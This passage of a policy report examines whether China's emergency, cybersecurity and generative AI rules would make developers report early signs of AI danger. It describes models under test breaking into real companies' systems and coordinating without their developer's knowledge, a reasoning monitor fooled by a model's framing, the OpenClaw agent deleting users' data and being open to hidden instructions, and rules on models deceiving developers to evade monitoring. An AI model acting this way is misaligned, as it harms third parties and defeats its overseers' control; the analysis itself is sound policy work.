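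In a June 2025 notice, the National Energy Administration asked employees of power companies to report bosses who order them to break safety rules or do dangerous work, and people who disable safety monitors. But an employee who reports her boss through the company's own scheme must still trust someone else in the company to protect her.

A draft regulation on workplace hazards, which the Ministry of Emergency Management published in January 2026, would make reward schemes compulsory. A firm that had no scheme and ignored an order to set one up would face a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan. Firms would have three days to report any major hazard they found themselves. Concealing one could bring a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, even without an accident, whereas a firm that reported and removed it would face no administrative penalty. This would largely remove the harm condition for firms and reduce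 the penalties they risk by being honest. The draft also lets anyone report a hazard to a regulator and provides for disciplining officials who mishandle tip-offs. But it has no clause on retaliation, so an employee who revealed a hazard that her firm had concealed would still depend on the narrow protection in the Work Safety Law.

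## What must an AI developer in China report today?

An AI developer in China must report cyberattacks and system failures that do enough damage, security flaws in the products it offers, and illegal content that its models generate for the public. None of the main AI and cybersecurity rules clearly requires it to report that an unreleased model has shown a dangerous ability in a test. The Emergency Response Law's general duty to report abnormal signs also applies to AI companies, but the law does not define what counts as an abnormal sign in a model.

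### AI in emergency planning

AI became part of China's emergency planning in February 2025, when the national plan listed AI security (人工智能安全, which can also mean AI safety) among the many fields that public authorities are to monitor. The plan does not require AI developers to send the authorities data.

AI appears nowhere else in the plan. The plan lists cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents under accidents, and makes the Communist Party's central cyberspace office responsible for coordinating the response to them. It has no category for AI emergencies and names no department to handle them. A cyberattack by an AI system would fit the existing categories well. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, health officials or the police would probably see the case first, as an outbreak or a crime, and might not know that AI was involved.

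*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) treats the mention of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, also described AI as becoming part of emergency planning, but noted that detailed measures for the most advanced systems had yet to appear. The second reading fits the text better, because AI is one entry in a long list. Its inclusion shows that officials have noticed the subject but gives little indication of which dangers they have in mind.

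Political leaders have been more explicit. At a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, on 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, Zhang and colleagues report. According to Xinhua, he also wanted better institutions for regulating AI. Two months earlier, another Politburo session had placed AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention, workplace safety and food safety. Such speeches do not bind companies, but ministries and standards bodies use them to decide what to work on.

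### Cybersecurity incidents

The most detailed reporting duty comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI. CAC is the government name of the central cyberspace office. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one. They are not specific to AI, but they cover any company that offers a chatbot or sells access to a model over the internet.

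The CAC's official answers to reporters (2025) define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human act, a vulnerability, a defect or a natural event. Reporting deadlines depend on who runs the network.

| Who runs the network | First report goes to | Deadline | Onward report of serious and especially serious incidents |
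|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The department that oversees its protection, and the police | 1 hour | To the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and state bodies and their affiliates | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |

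The 30-minute limit applies to the department that receives the report, and the company itself has an hour. Most AI developers probably belong in the last row, unless the authorities have designated their systems as critical infrastructure. On paper, news of a serious incident at such a company should reach Beijing within five hours. The report goes directly to the province, so county and city officials cannot hold it back. The provincial office can still classify an incident as merely large, and the measures then do not require it to inform Beijing.

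Lawyers and translators differ on when the four-hour reporting period begins. In China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the measures, a company must assess and report an incident once it becomes aware of it. In Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), the period begins when the incident occurs. The first reading is more practical, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found, but it gives companies that monitor their systems poorly more time after an incident to report it.

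Companies have to report only incidents graded large or worse. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), an incident is large if it meets any of several tests:

- it stops critical infrastructure for 10 minutes or its main functions for 30;
- it exposes the personal information of more than 1 million people;
- it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan;
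- it involves the leak or theft of data that the state classes as important;
- it poses some other relatively serious threat to national security, social order or the public interest.

A chatbot company that leaks the conversations of 900,000 users and loses 4 million yuan falls below both numerical thresholds, although it may still have to report the leak under the last criterion or under personal information law. The last criterion mentions threats, but it applies only to events that already count as incidents, and the definition of an incident requires harm to a network, a system or data. A threat can therefore raise the grade of a small breach, but a worrying test result alone probably does not count as an incident.

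The measures make it easier for a company to report an incident before it knows all the facts. If it cannot yet establish the cause, effects or likely course of the incident, it can first report which systems are affected, when and where the incident happened, what damage it has seen and what it has done in response. It can report the rest later, and must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. The company therefore has less reason to wait than the county officials in the leaking tank example, who had to choose between an early report and a confirmed one.

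Companies must require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract or other means, to tell them promptly about any incident the contractors detect. The measures also encourage members of the public to report incidents, and the CAC has opened a hotline (12387), a website, an email address, a fax line and two channels on the messaging service WeChat. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, hosts several of these, so an engineer can report to a national body without going through her employer or a local government. The measures do not promise her confidentiality or protection from retaliation.

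The measures rely on the penalties in the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. Under Articles 10 and 11, the CAC can penalise a company that breaks the reporting rules, and the penalty is heavier if a late, false, concealed or omitted report causes serious harm. Unlike Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law, the measures don't make harm a condition for a penalty. Their weakness is that they only require companies to report harmful incidents.

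A company may also receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the damage and reported on time. This gives careful companies less to fear from reporting honestly. A company that neglected its security before the incident cannot count on leniency, although it probably has the most to hide. Leniency is also at the CAC's discretion, so a company cannot be sure of it when deciding whether to report.

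### Data, product flaws and illegal content

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also has a trial emergency plan for data security incidents, which cites the Emergency Response Law as one of its legal bases. The plan covers incidents in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, if this harms national security, the public interest or the lawful interests of a person or organisation. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, could qualify even if the thief has not used them, because the theft arguably harms the developer's interests. The definition does not cover a dangerous model that stays in the developer's possession.

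The CAC's measures are based on the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee amended on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment added a clause committing the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion organisation, advises companies that this clause is a statement of principle and imposes no direct legal obligations on them. Older parts of the law matter more in practice. Network operators must report incidents that endanger network security. Under Article 23 of the amended text, they must also monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months, which could help an investigator find out later what a company knew.

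Under Article 24 of the law, a company that finds a security defect, vulnerability or similar risk in its network product or service must fix it immediately, tell users and report it to the authorities, even if it has caused no harm. The State Council's Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, impose a similar duty and set a 24-hour deadline for reporting flaws that endanger national security or the public interest.

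How much of AI safety this duty covers depends on what counts as a defect. A hidden backdoor in a model fits well, and so does a weakness that lets someone trick a chatbot into revealing other people's data. A model's ability to plan a cyberattack is harder to call a defect, since the developer may have trained the model to be good at programming, in which case it is working as intended. The duty also concerns products and services that a company provides, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff can use.

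The 2023 interim measures on generative AI deal with AI directly. The CAC and six other bodies issued them in July, effective 15 August, and they apply to services offered to the public in China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report to the authorities. It must also report users it finds using the service for illegal activities. The measures set no deadline in hours for either report.

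A provider must report illegal content or illegal use even if nobody has been harmed. If a public chatbot gives a user a recipe for explosives, the provider must report it even if the user never builds a bomb. But the duty covers what a service has already produced, and it does not clearly extend to a developer who only suspects that a model could produce something worse.

Before launch, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with regulators under Article 17, according to Zhang and colleagues. This assessment is the closest China comes to requiring developers to report test results. Providers must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and are reasonably reliable. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 turns these aims into tests for 31 kinds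 of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems and focus less on preventing catastrophes. A model could presumably pass the assessment without being tested for whether it can help make a biological weapon.

The standard is also only recommended. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In the introduction, CSET doubted how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

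### Guidance and company promises

China has an emergency guide for generative AI. TC260, the national technical committee that writes cybersecurity and AI security standards, published a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The guide is advice on how to carry out the 2023 measures and creates no new legal duties.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the guide covers preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. Under the guide, providers should set up an incident response team, hold drills and install automatic alerts. They should immediately report incidents at "Level 3 and above" and use routine procedures for lesser ones. In Chinese emergency plans, level one is usually the most severe. If the guide uses the same numbering, level three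 corresponds to a large incident, and the guide has the same threshold for immediate reporting as the CAC's measures.

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues also mention model tampering and backdoors. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists the importance of the affected services and data and the severity of business losses among the factors that determine how serious an incident is. These factors suit a service that has broken down or been attacked, but not a dangerous ability found in a test, which has affected no service and caused no loss. Providers are also advised to monitor what users type and what the model answers, which could reveal an attempted misuse before it succeeds, but only if the model is already in use.

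TC260's emergency guide is mostly about more ordinary dangers, but TC260 has recognised larger ones elsewhere. The AI safety governance framework it publishes with CNCERT, which is also non-binding, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The September 2025 edition added preventing loss of control as a principle.

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed safety commitments of their own under the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to fund safety teams, test models before release and throughout their use, and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and other risks. A new version in July 2025 added a commitment to do more to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and five new companies joined.

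The first commitments included more transparency and outside oversight, but Concordia AI points out that they had no binding means of enforcement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks. This gave a state body a view of how companies test, but it was a one-off request about practices and did not require companies to report bad test results.

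DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks, including whether they can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. The company may have told the authorities privately, though the published commitments, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, did not require it to.

Officials can also learn about dangers from tests that developers do not control. In November 2025, CAICT published an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk, and that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT could run these tests because the models were already public. It would need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Testing also depends on CAICT's priorities, and the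 same report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, very severe but unlikely in the near term.

### Which duties apply before harm?

The table compares the main duties and promises. Even a binding duty that applies before harm occurs may not cover a danger found in testing, usually because it is limited to public services or a particular kind of problem.

| Source | Legal force | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Penalty | Must harm have happened? | Covers a danger found in testing? |
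|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC incident measures | Binding | Incident graded large or worse | Usually the provincial CAC office, 4 hours | Under other laws, heavier if misreporting causes serious harm | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, product flaws | Binding | Defect, vulnerability or similar risk | Authorities, 24 hours in some cases under the data regulations | Under the law | No | Sometimes, for products on offer |
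| Generative AI measures, Article 14 | Binding | Illegal content or illegal use | Authorities, no limit in hours | Under other laws, or a warning, correction or suspension | No | Only illegal content the provider finds |
| Generative AI measures, Article 17 | Binding | Launch of certain public services | Regulators, before launch | As for Article 14 | No | Mainly content and reliability |
| TC260 guide | Guidance | Security incident | Authorities, immediately for the higher levels | None | Usually | Not clearly |
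| Company commitments | Voluntary | No specific event | No fixed recipient or deadline | None | No | Testing promised, reporting not |

The rules already cover some problems before anyone has been hurt, so China's regulators evidently do not object in principle to early reports. Regulators ask for early reports when they know what to look for, such as banned text or a software vulnerability. The rules contain no comparable list of model capabilities.

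According to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If a Chinese developer's model did this to a Chinese company, the victim would have to report the intrusion if the damage was large enough. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to report it, because the damaged network belongs to someone else, but the developer might need to contact the police. If the model had shown the same skill in a sealed test environment, neither company would have an incident to report because no network was harmed, even though the sealed test would have given the authorities more time to act.

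Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a different gap. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open models over the past year, according to research that iFeng cites, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computers, so if it causes damage there, the developer has no logs and may never hear about it. The duty to report under the CAC's measures falls on whoever runs the affected network in China.

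### Plans for an AI law

A national AI law could settle some of these questions, but China did not have one as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin. The State Council first announced plans for one in 2023, but in March 2025 the Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation. Late that year, Concordia AI concluded that lawmakers were still considering a comprehensive law but did not treat it as urgent. Two groups of legal scholars had meanwhile written model laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one group, called for faster legislation but acknowledged that China's legal scholars disagreed on the need for it.

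The government's language became firmer in 2026. In March, the draft five-year plan called for refining AI regulations but gave no details, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The technology news site TMTPost reported that on 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the agency would speed up work on the AI law.

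At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the agency's innovation department, repeated the promise of faster legislation. She said the government would set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, regulate important uses and regularly update outdated provisions. Companies would get transition periods and guidance to make compliance easier, and regulatory sandboxes to test new products under supervision. The planning agency can push a bill forward, but the legislature has to pass it. iFeng's account of the press conference gives no date for a draft.

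Wang said that several AI security incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped respond to one of them, according to Sina Finance (2026). She called for countries to work together on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response. China and the United States had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) is a draft international guideline on managing generative AI security incidents. China's industry ministry is among its sponsors and submitted it to the United Nations telecommunications agency in August.

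According to iFeng's paraphrase of the November announcement, developers and operators will need to manage risks better and proactively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The disclosure part may matter most to developers. "Risks" is broader than "incidents", so a binding rule with that wording could cover a danger found in testing. But iFeng's account does not specify whether companies would disclose risks to a regulator or to the public, how serious a risk would have to be, or how quickly they would have to disclose it.

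## Would an early sign of AI danger reach Beijing?

If a Chinese developer found an early sign of danger in one of its models today, Beijing would probably not learn of it through the Emergency Response Law. For a warning to reach Beijing that way, someone at the company has to notice the problem, a reporting duty has to apply, the company has to tell an authority, the authority has to understand the report, and officials have to pass it up. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, the warning would get through only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

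That figure is only an illustration, because some steps are more reliable than others, and which step is weakest depends on the danger. Three cases show this: a dangerous capability found in a test, a break-in by a model under test, and an agent that deletes its users' data. The first two are hypothetical for a Chinese developer, although the break-in is based on real incidents at American companies in 2026.

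### Case one: a dangerous capability in an internal test

Suppose a Chinese developer has nearly finished a new model. Its safety team asks people with no laboratory training to plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Half of those who use the model write a plan that experts consider workable, compared with one in ten of those who use a search engine. The model has never left the company's servers, and nobody has been harmed.

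The team knows this only because it chose to run the test, which no Chinese rule clearly requires. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines a related danger, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. It finds that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators.

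Outsiders cannot easily tell how many Chinese developers run such tests, because few publish the results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* names five developers that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, all owned by American companies. It links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the difference may be due more to law than to how much each company cares about safety.

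The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is an exception. It has published results from its own frontier risk evaluations and a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. But a public laboratory has less to lose from publishing than a company with a product to sell. A company can also look for these dangers without telling the public, as DeepSeek did with its unpublished tests. The chance that staff would notice the problem therefore probably varies widely between developers.

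It is hard to say which duty applies once the team has its result. Article 35 of the Emergency Response Law requires an organisation to report emergencies that might occur within it (本单位), and an outbreak caused by one of the model's users would occur somewhere else. Article 60 has no such limit and covers any abnormal sign that an emergency may occur. The safety team could argue that its result is such a sign. The company's lawyers could answer that nobody is in danger until the company releases the model, its safeguards fail, and a user with the necessary materials and skill decides to act. Both readings are defensible, and a company that wrongly adopts the lawyers' reading risks little, because the law's fines for firms do not cover a failure to report.

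So the company largely decides for itself whether to report an early sign of danger, and competition gives it a reason not to. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all adopted it or a spin-off within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Companies including MiniMax and Moonshot released their own versions. In a market that moves this fast, a company that delayed by a month could lose customers to a rival that never ran the test.

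The company may also fear that regulators would stop the launch, because a report would give them a reason to hold the model back at its pre-launch security assessment. No rule specifies what regulators should do about a dangerous test result, so the company cannot predict whether they would ask for better safeguards or suspend the whole project.

Doubt about what the result means is a better reason to wait. A written plan may not produce a working pathogen, and the experts who judged the plans could be wrong. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. They also point out that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Each extra test is sensible in itself, but the team can always run another before telling anyone, even as the launch date approaches.

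The company also has reasons to report the danger. If the danger later became public, an early report would be the company's best evidence of good faith. State testers might find the same capability after release, since CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The company may also need help it cannot buy, such as from government biologists who can judge whether the plans would work. Some employees will want to report because they are worried. These reasons probably matter more at a large firm that regularly deals with regulators than at a start-up that needs its next launch to stay in business.

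Suppose the company does tell its district government. Officials must verify the report immediately, but a district office is unlikely to have anyone who can repeat the experiment, so it would have to rely on the company's account or find experts elsewhere. It would then have to fit the danger into the law's categories. Deliberate use of a pathogen could be classed as a public health event or a social security event. Early reports under Article 62 depend on an emergency's grade, but social security events are not graded. Article 69 applies only once such an event is imminent. A cautious official could conclude that no article requires him to pass the report to higher authorities.

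An official could be blamed either for alarming the province over a test score or for keeping it to himself. Passing the report up would at least share the responsibility, so he might well do so if he understood the result.

If an early sign of danger failed to reach Beijing in this case, the most likely reason would be that the law doesn't clearly require the developer to report it, which leaves the decision to a company with strong reasons to wait. This gap is fairly certain because it follows from the wording of the law. How developers would behave is much less certain, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a company that told the CAC in private from one that told nobody.

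### Case two: a model under test breaks into another company

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the American developer Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs.

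The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

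Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get online. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from public repositories in the other two. The AI security company Irregular ran the tests for both Google and Anthropic.

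The developers were slow to notice. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed happened in April, but the company did not find it until late July. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had detected the intrusion. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and it found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at OpenAI learned that before the breach, the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

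It is less clear when Google learned of the incidents. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), the company kept them quiet for months. But Irregular told Sabin that it notified the developers in late July, so Google may have known for less than two months. Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

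Suppose a Chinese developer's model does the same thing to a company in another province. The developer's staff could easily miss the break-in, because nobody reads most test records and the model describes its actions as an exercise. Automatic monitoring helps, but such descriptions can mislead it too. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the software package incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A second type of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

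Anthropic took only a day to find the first three incidents once OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. Chinese developers have had the same reason since July, and so have their regulators, because state media covered the subject. Xinhua published *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) the day after Google's confirmation.

If staff do notice, they might still not have to report. A few hundred rows of data and 15 affected machines are probably far below the numerical thresholds in the CAC's measures, and Google said its incidents had caused no damage. Only the vaguer test of a serious threat to security or public order might apply. The general law fits better than it did in the first case, because a model that has already entered real systems is a more convincing abnormal sign than a test score. The next target could be a hospital or a power company. But the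 developer could argue that it has closed the connection and the danger is over.

At least three organisations are now involved (the developer, the tester and the victim), and a report from any one of them would be enough. But the victim may not know about the incident, and the tester has reasons not to report it, because it depends on developers for business and may share the blame. A source told Sabin that the American developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. When responsibility is unclear, the developer and the tester can each expect the other to report.

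The developer also has reason to hesitate because breaking into a computer system can be a crime, and reporting it would be an admission. But the victim might eventually find the intrusion and trace it to the developer, a risk that a developer hiding only a test result does not face.

The provincial CAC office would understand a break-in more easily than a biology experiment, since it already handles reports of cyberattacks. But it might record the cause as a configuration mistake that the developer has since fixed, and ignore how the model behaved. Even the developers have found their models' behavior hard to judge. Google did not consider its incidents a case of misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or acting in ways that its developers did not intend. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. After further experiments, it concluded that its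 models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. An official who read only the July account would have seen little reason to alert Beijing to anything more than a test that had been connected incorrectly.

The break-in would most likely go unreported because nobody noticed it. The evidence for this conclusion is better than for the one about the first case, since it comes from real incidents at well-funded companies. But Irregular ran many of the tests involved, so one firm's mistakes may make the problem look more widespread than it is. Chinese developers that searched their records after July may also be better prepared than the American ones were.

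### Case three: a deployed agent deletes its users' data

OpenClaw, open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, uses a language model to operate a computer. Its users let it read files, run programs and install extensions. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report, reports that the agent deleted users' emails and data from their hard drives.

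CNCERT issued an alert about OpenClaw on 10 March 2026. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that CNCERT warned the software might misunderstand a command and delete important information in emails. Most of the alert concerned attackers, who could use malicious plugins or hide instructions in web pages to steal passwords and keys. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile".

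Suppose a Chinese cloud company offers an agent like this, and over a month the agent deletes the work folders of several hundred users. Each user notices the missing files, but some blame a faulty disk or their own instructions. The company can see a pattern only if somebody there compares the complaints. If the agent runs on users' own computers, the company may have no record of the deletions.

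The CAC's thresholds are poorly suited to this kind of harm. One counts people whose personal information has leaked, which doesn't cover deleted files. Another requires direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. If each user lost work worth 2,000 yuan, the agent would have to delete the files of more than 2,500 people before the company had to report on that ground. The Cybersecurity Law's duty to report product defects fits better, because it does not depend on the amount of damage, and an agent that deletes files against its user's wishes is not working as intended.

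The company can still dispute whose defect it is. With OpenClaw, Steinberger wrote the software, a cloud company offers one-click installation, another firm may supply the language model, and a stranger may have written the plugin. The user also gave the agent permission to change files.

A complaint about OpenClaw to local officials might reach people who were promoting it. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counts six districts that published draft subsidy packages for the software within a week in early March. Shenzhen's Longgang district was first, on 7 March, with up to 10 million yuan in equity financing. A high-tech zone in Hefei offered a package of the same size, including computing vouchers, data and equity support. Cheng argues that districts are starting to compete over how many agents run in their territory and how much computing power those agents use.

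These subsidies give officials a stake in the software's success. An official whose results depend on how many agents are running has little reason to spread news that would make people switch them off. If the district has invested in the company, it also loses money when the product fails, and the officials who approved the investment may have to justify it. In the first two cases, officials could have an even larger stake if the developer were the district's best-known company.

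Central warnings did not end the promotion. On 14 March, four days after CNCERT's alert, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed the software for visitors for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. This shows that district officials were willing to promote a product that national agencies considered risky, but not that they hid anything. Other officials took the risks into account. Wuxi's draft required cloud platforms to block the agent's access to folders with sensitive data, Baptista reported for Reuters. Officials who have acknowledged a risk in writing can report a fault without admitting that they overlooked the risk.

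Local officials can understand that files have disappeared without technical training, but they may treat each case as a separate consumer dispute, much as the hospital in Tianshui never connected the children's lead results. Several hundred lost folders are also unlikely to look like a serious emergency, so Article 62 would not require the district to report them.

The weakest point is therefore the step from many small complaints to one reportable problem. I have only moderate confidence in this, because Beijing did learn of OpenClaw's deletion risk. Caixin Global's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports that CNCERT cited existing cases of operational errors, hidden instructions and malicious plugins. The press accounts of the alert mention no report from a local government, so CNCERT may have learned of these cases from users, security researchers or the news.

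### Could Beijing hear directly from developers?

The response to OpenClaw is also the best evidence that the local route may not matter much for AI. CNCERT, which is part of the CAC's system (Trivium China, *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy*, 2026), issued its alert three days after Longgang published its plan. By 12 March, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform had published advice that it drew up directly with agent providers, security firms and operators of vulnerability-reporting platforms. The advice was to limit the agent's permissions, require human approval or a second confirmation before the agent deleted files, and keep detailed logs.

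Other central bodies followed. On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were exposed to the public internet (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association issued guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). A notice carried by Huanqiu warned industrial firms that the agent could ignore an operator's legitimate instructions, stop a production line or cause a safety accident. The central bodies were therefore considering physical harm before any had been reported, and they did not need a county government to prompt them.

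China also has few frontier developers. The general law has to work through more than 2,800 county-level governments, whereas 22 companies have signed a version of the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, and fewer train the most capable models. The CAC already deals with these companies when they register their public services. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* credits the CAC with technical fluency and closeness to senior leaders. CAICT can test released models without waiting for a report, as it did with 15 in 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT published most of its results without naming the models. The industry ministry may therefore know more about the models' risks than the public does.

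This argument is strong for products already on the market. Anyone could install OpenClaw and read its code, so CNCERT could study it without Steinberger's help. It could not study an unreleased model on a company's own servers that way. Direct contact bypasses the county, but the developer still has to notice the danger, recognize a duty to report it and decide to do so. If each of those three steps had an 80% chance of success, even a perfect connection to Beijing would raise the overall chance of a warning arriving only from about 33% to 51%.

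Personal contact could make it easier for a company to speak up, since it might mention a worrying result to an official it knows before it would send a formal report. But that official's agency also decides whether the company can launch its next product.

It is also unclear how well Beijing could assess a warning that reached it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. It lists at least eight Chinese bodies that have a role, from the CAC to the armed forces. CAICT's expanded benchmark and a new AI safety working group at TC260 suggest that technical skill is growing, but neither body can order a developer to stop. Karson and Koh are confident in the CAC but describe domestic incident reporting in both China and the United States as underdeveloped.

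OpenClaw was an easier test than a new capability would be, because its main dangers were weak passwords, bad plugins and excessive permissions, which cybersecurity agencies have dealt with for decades. Still, China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* found no unified central policy on the software, and suggested that the authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments while worrying about security. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A developer that phoned the CAC on the day of its test might reach an official who understood the result but had no rule for deciding whether it was an emergency.

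## What would have to change to make these rules work for AI?

To work for AI, the Emergency Response Law would mainly need a new trigger for reporting. Article 60's duty to report abnormal signs suits AI, but nobody has defined what counts as an abnormal sign in an AI model. Lawmakers could keep more of the law's other provisions, such as its ban on interfering with reports. They could also borrow from AI rules in the United States and Europe, although those rules mostly deal with harm that has already happened.

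### AI reporting rules elsewhere

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

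- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed.

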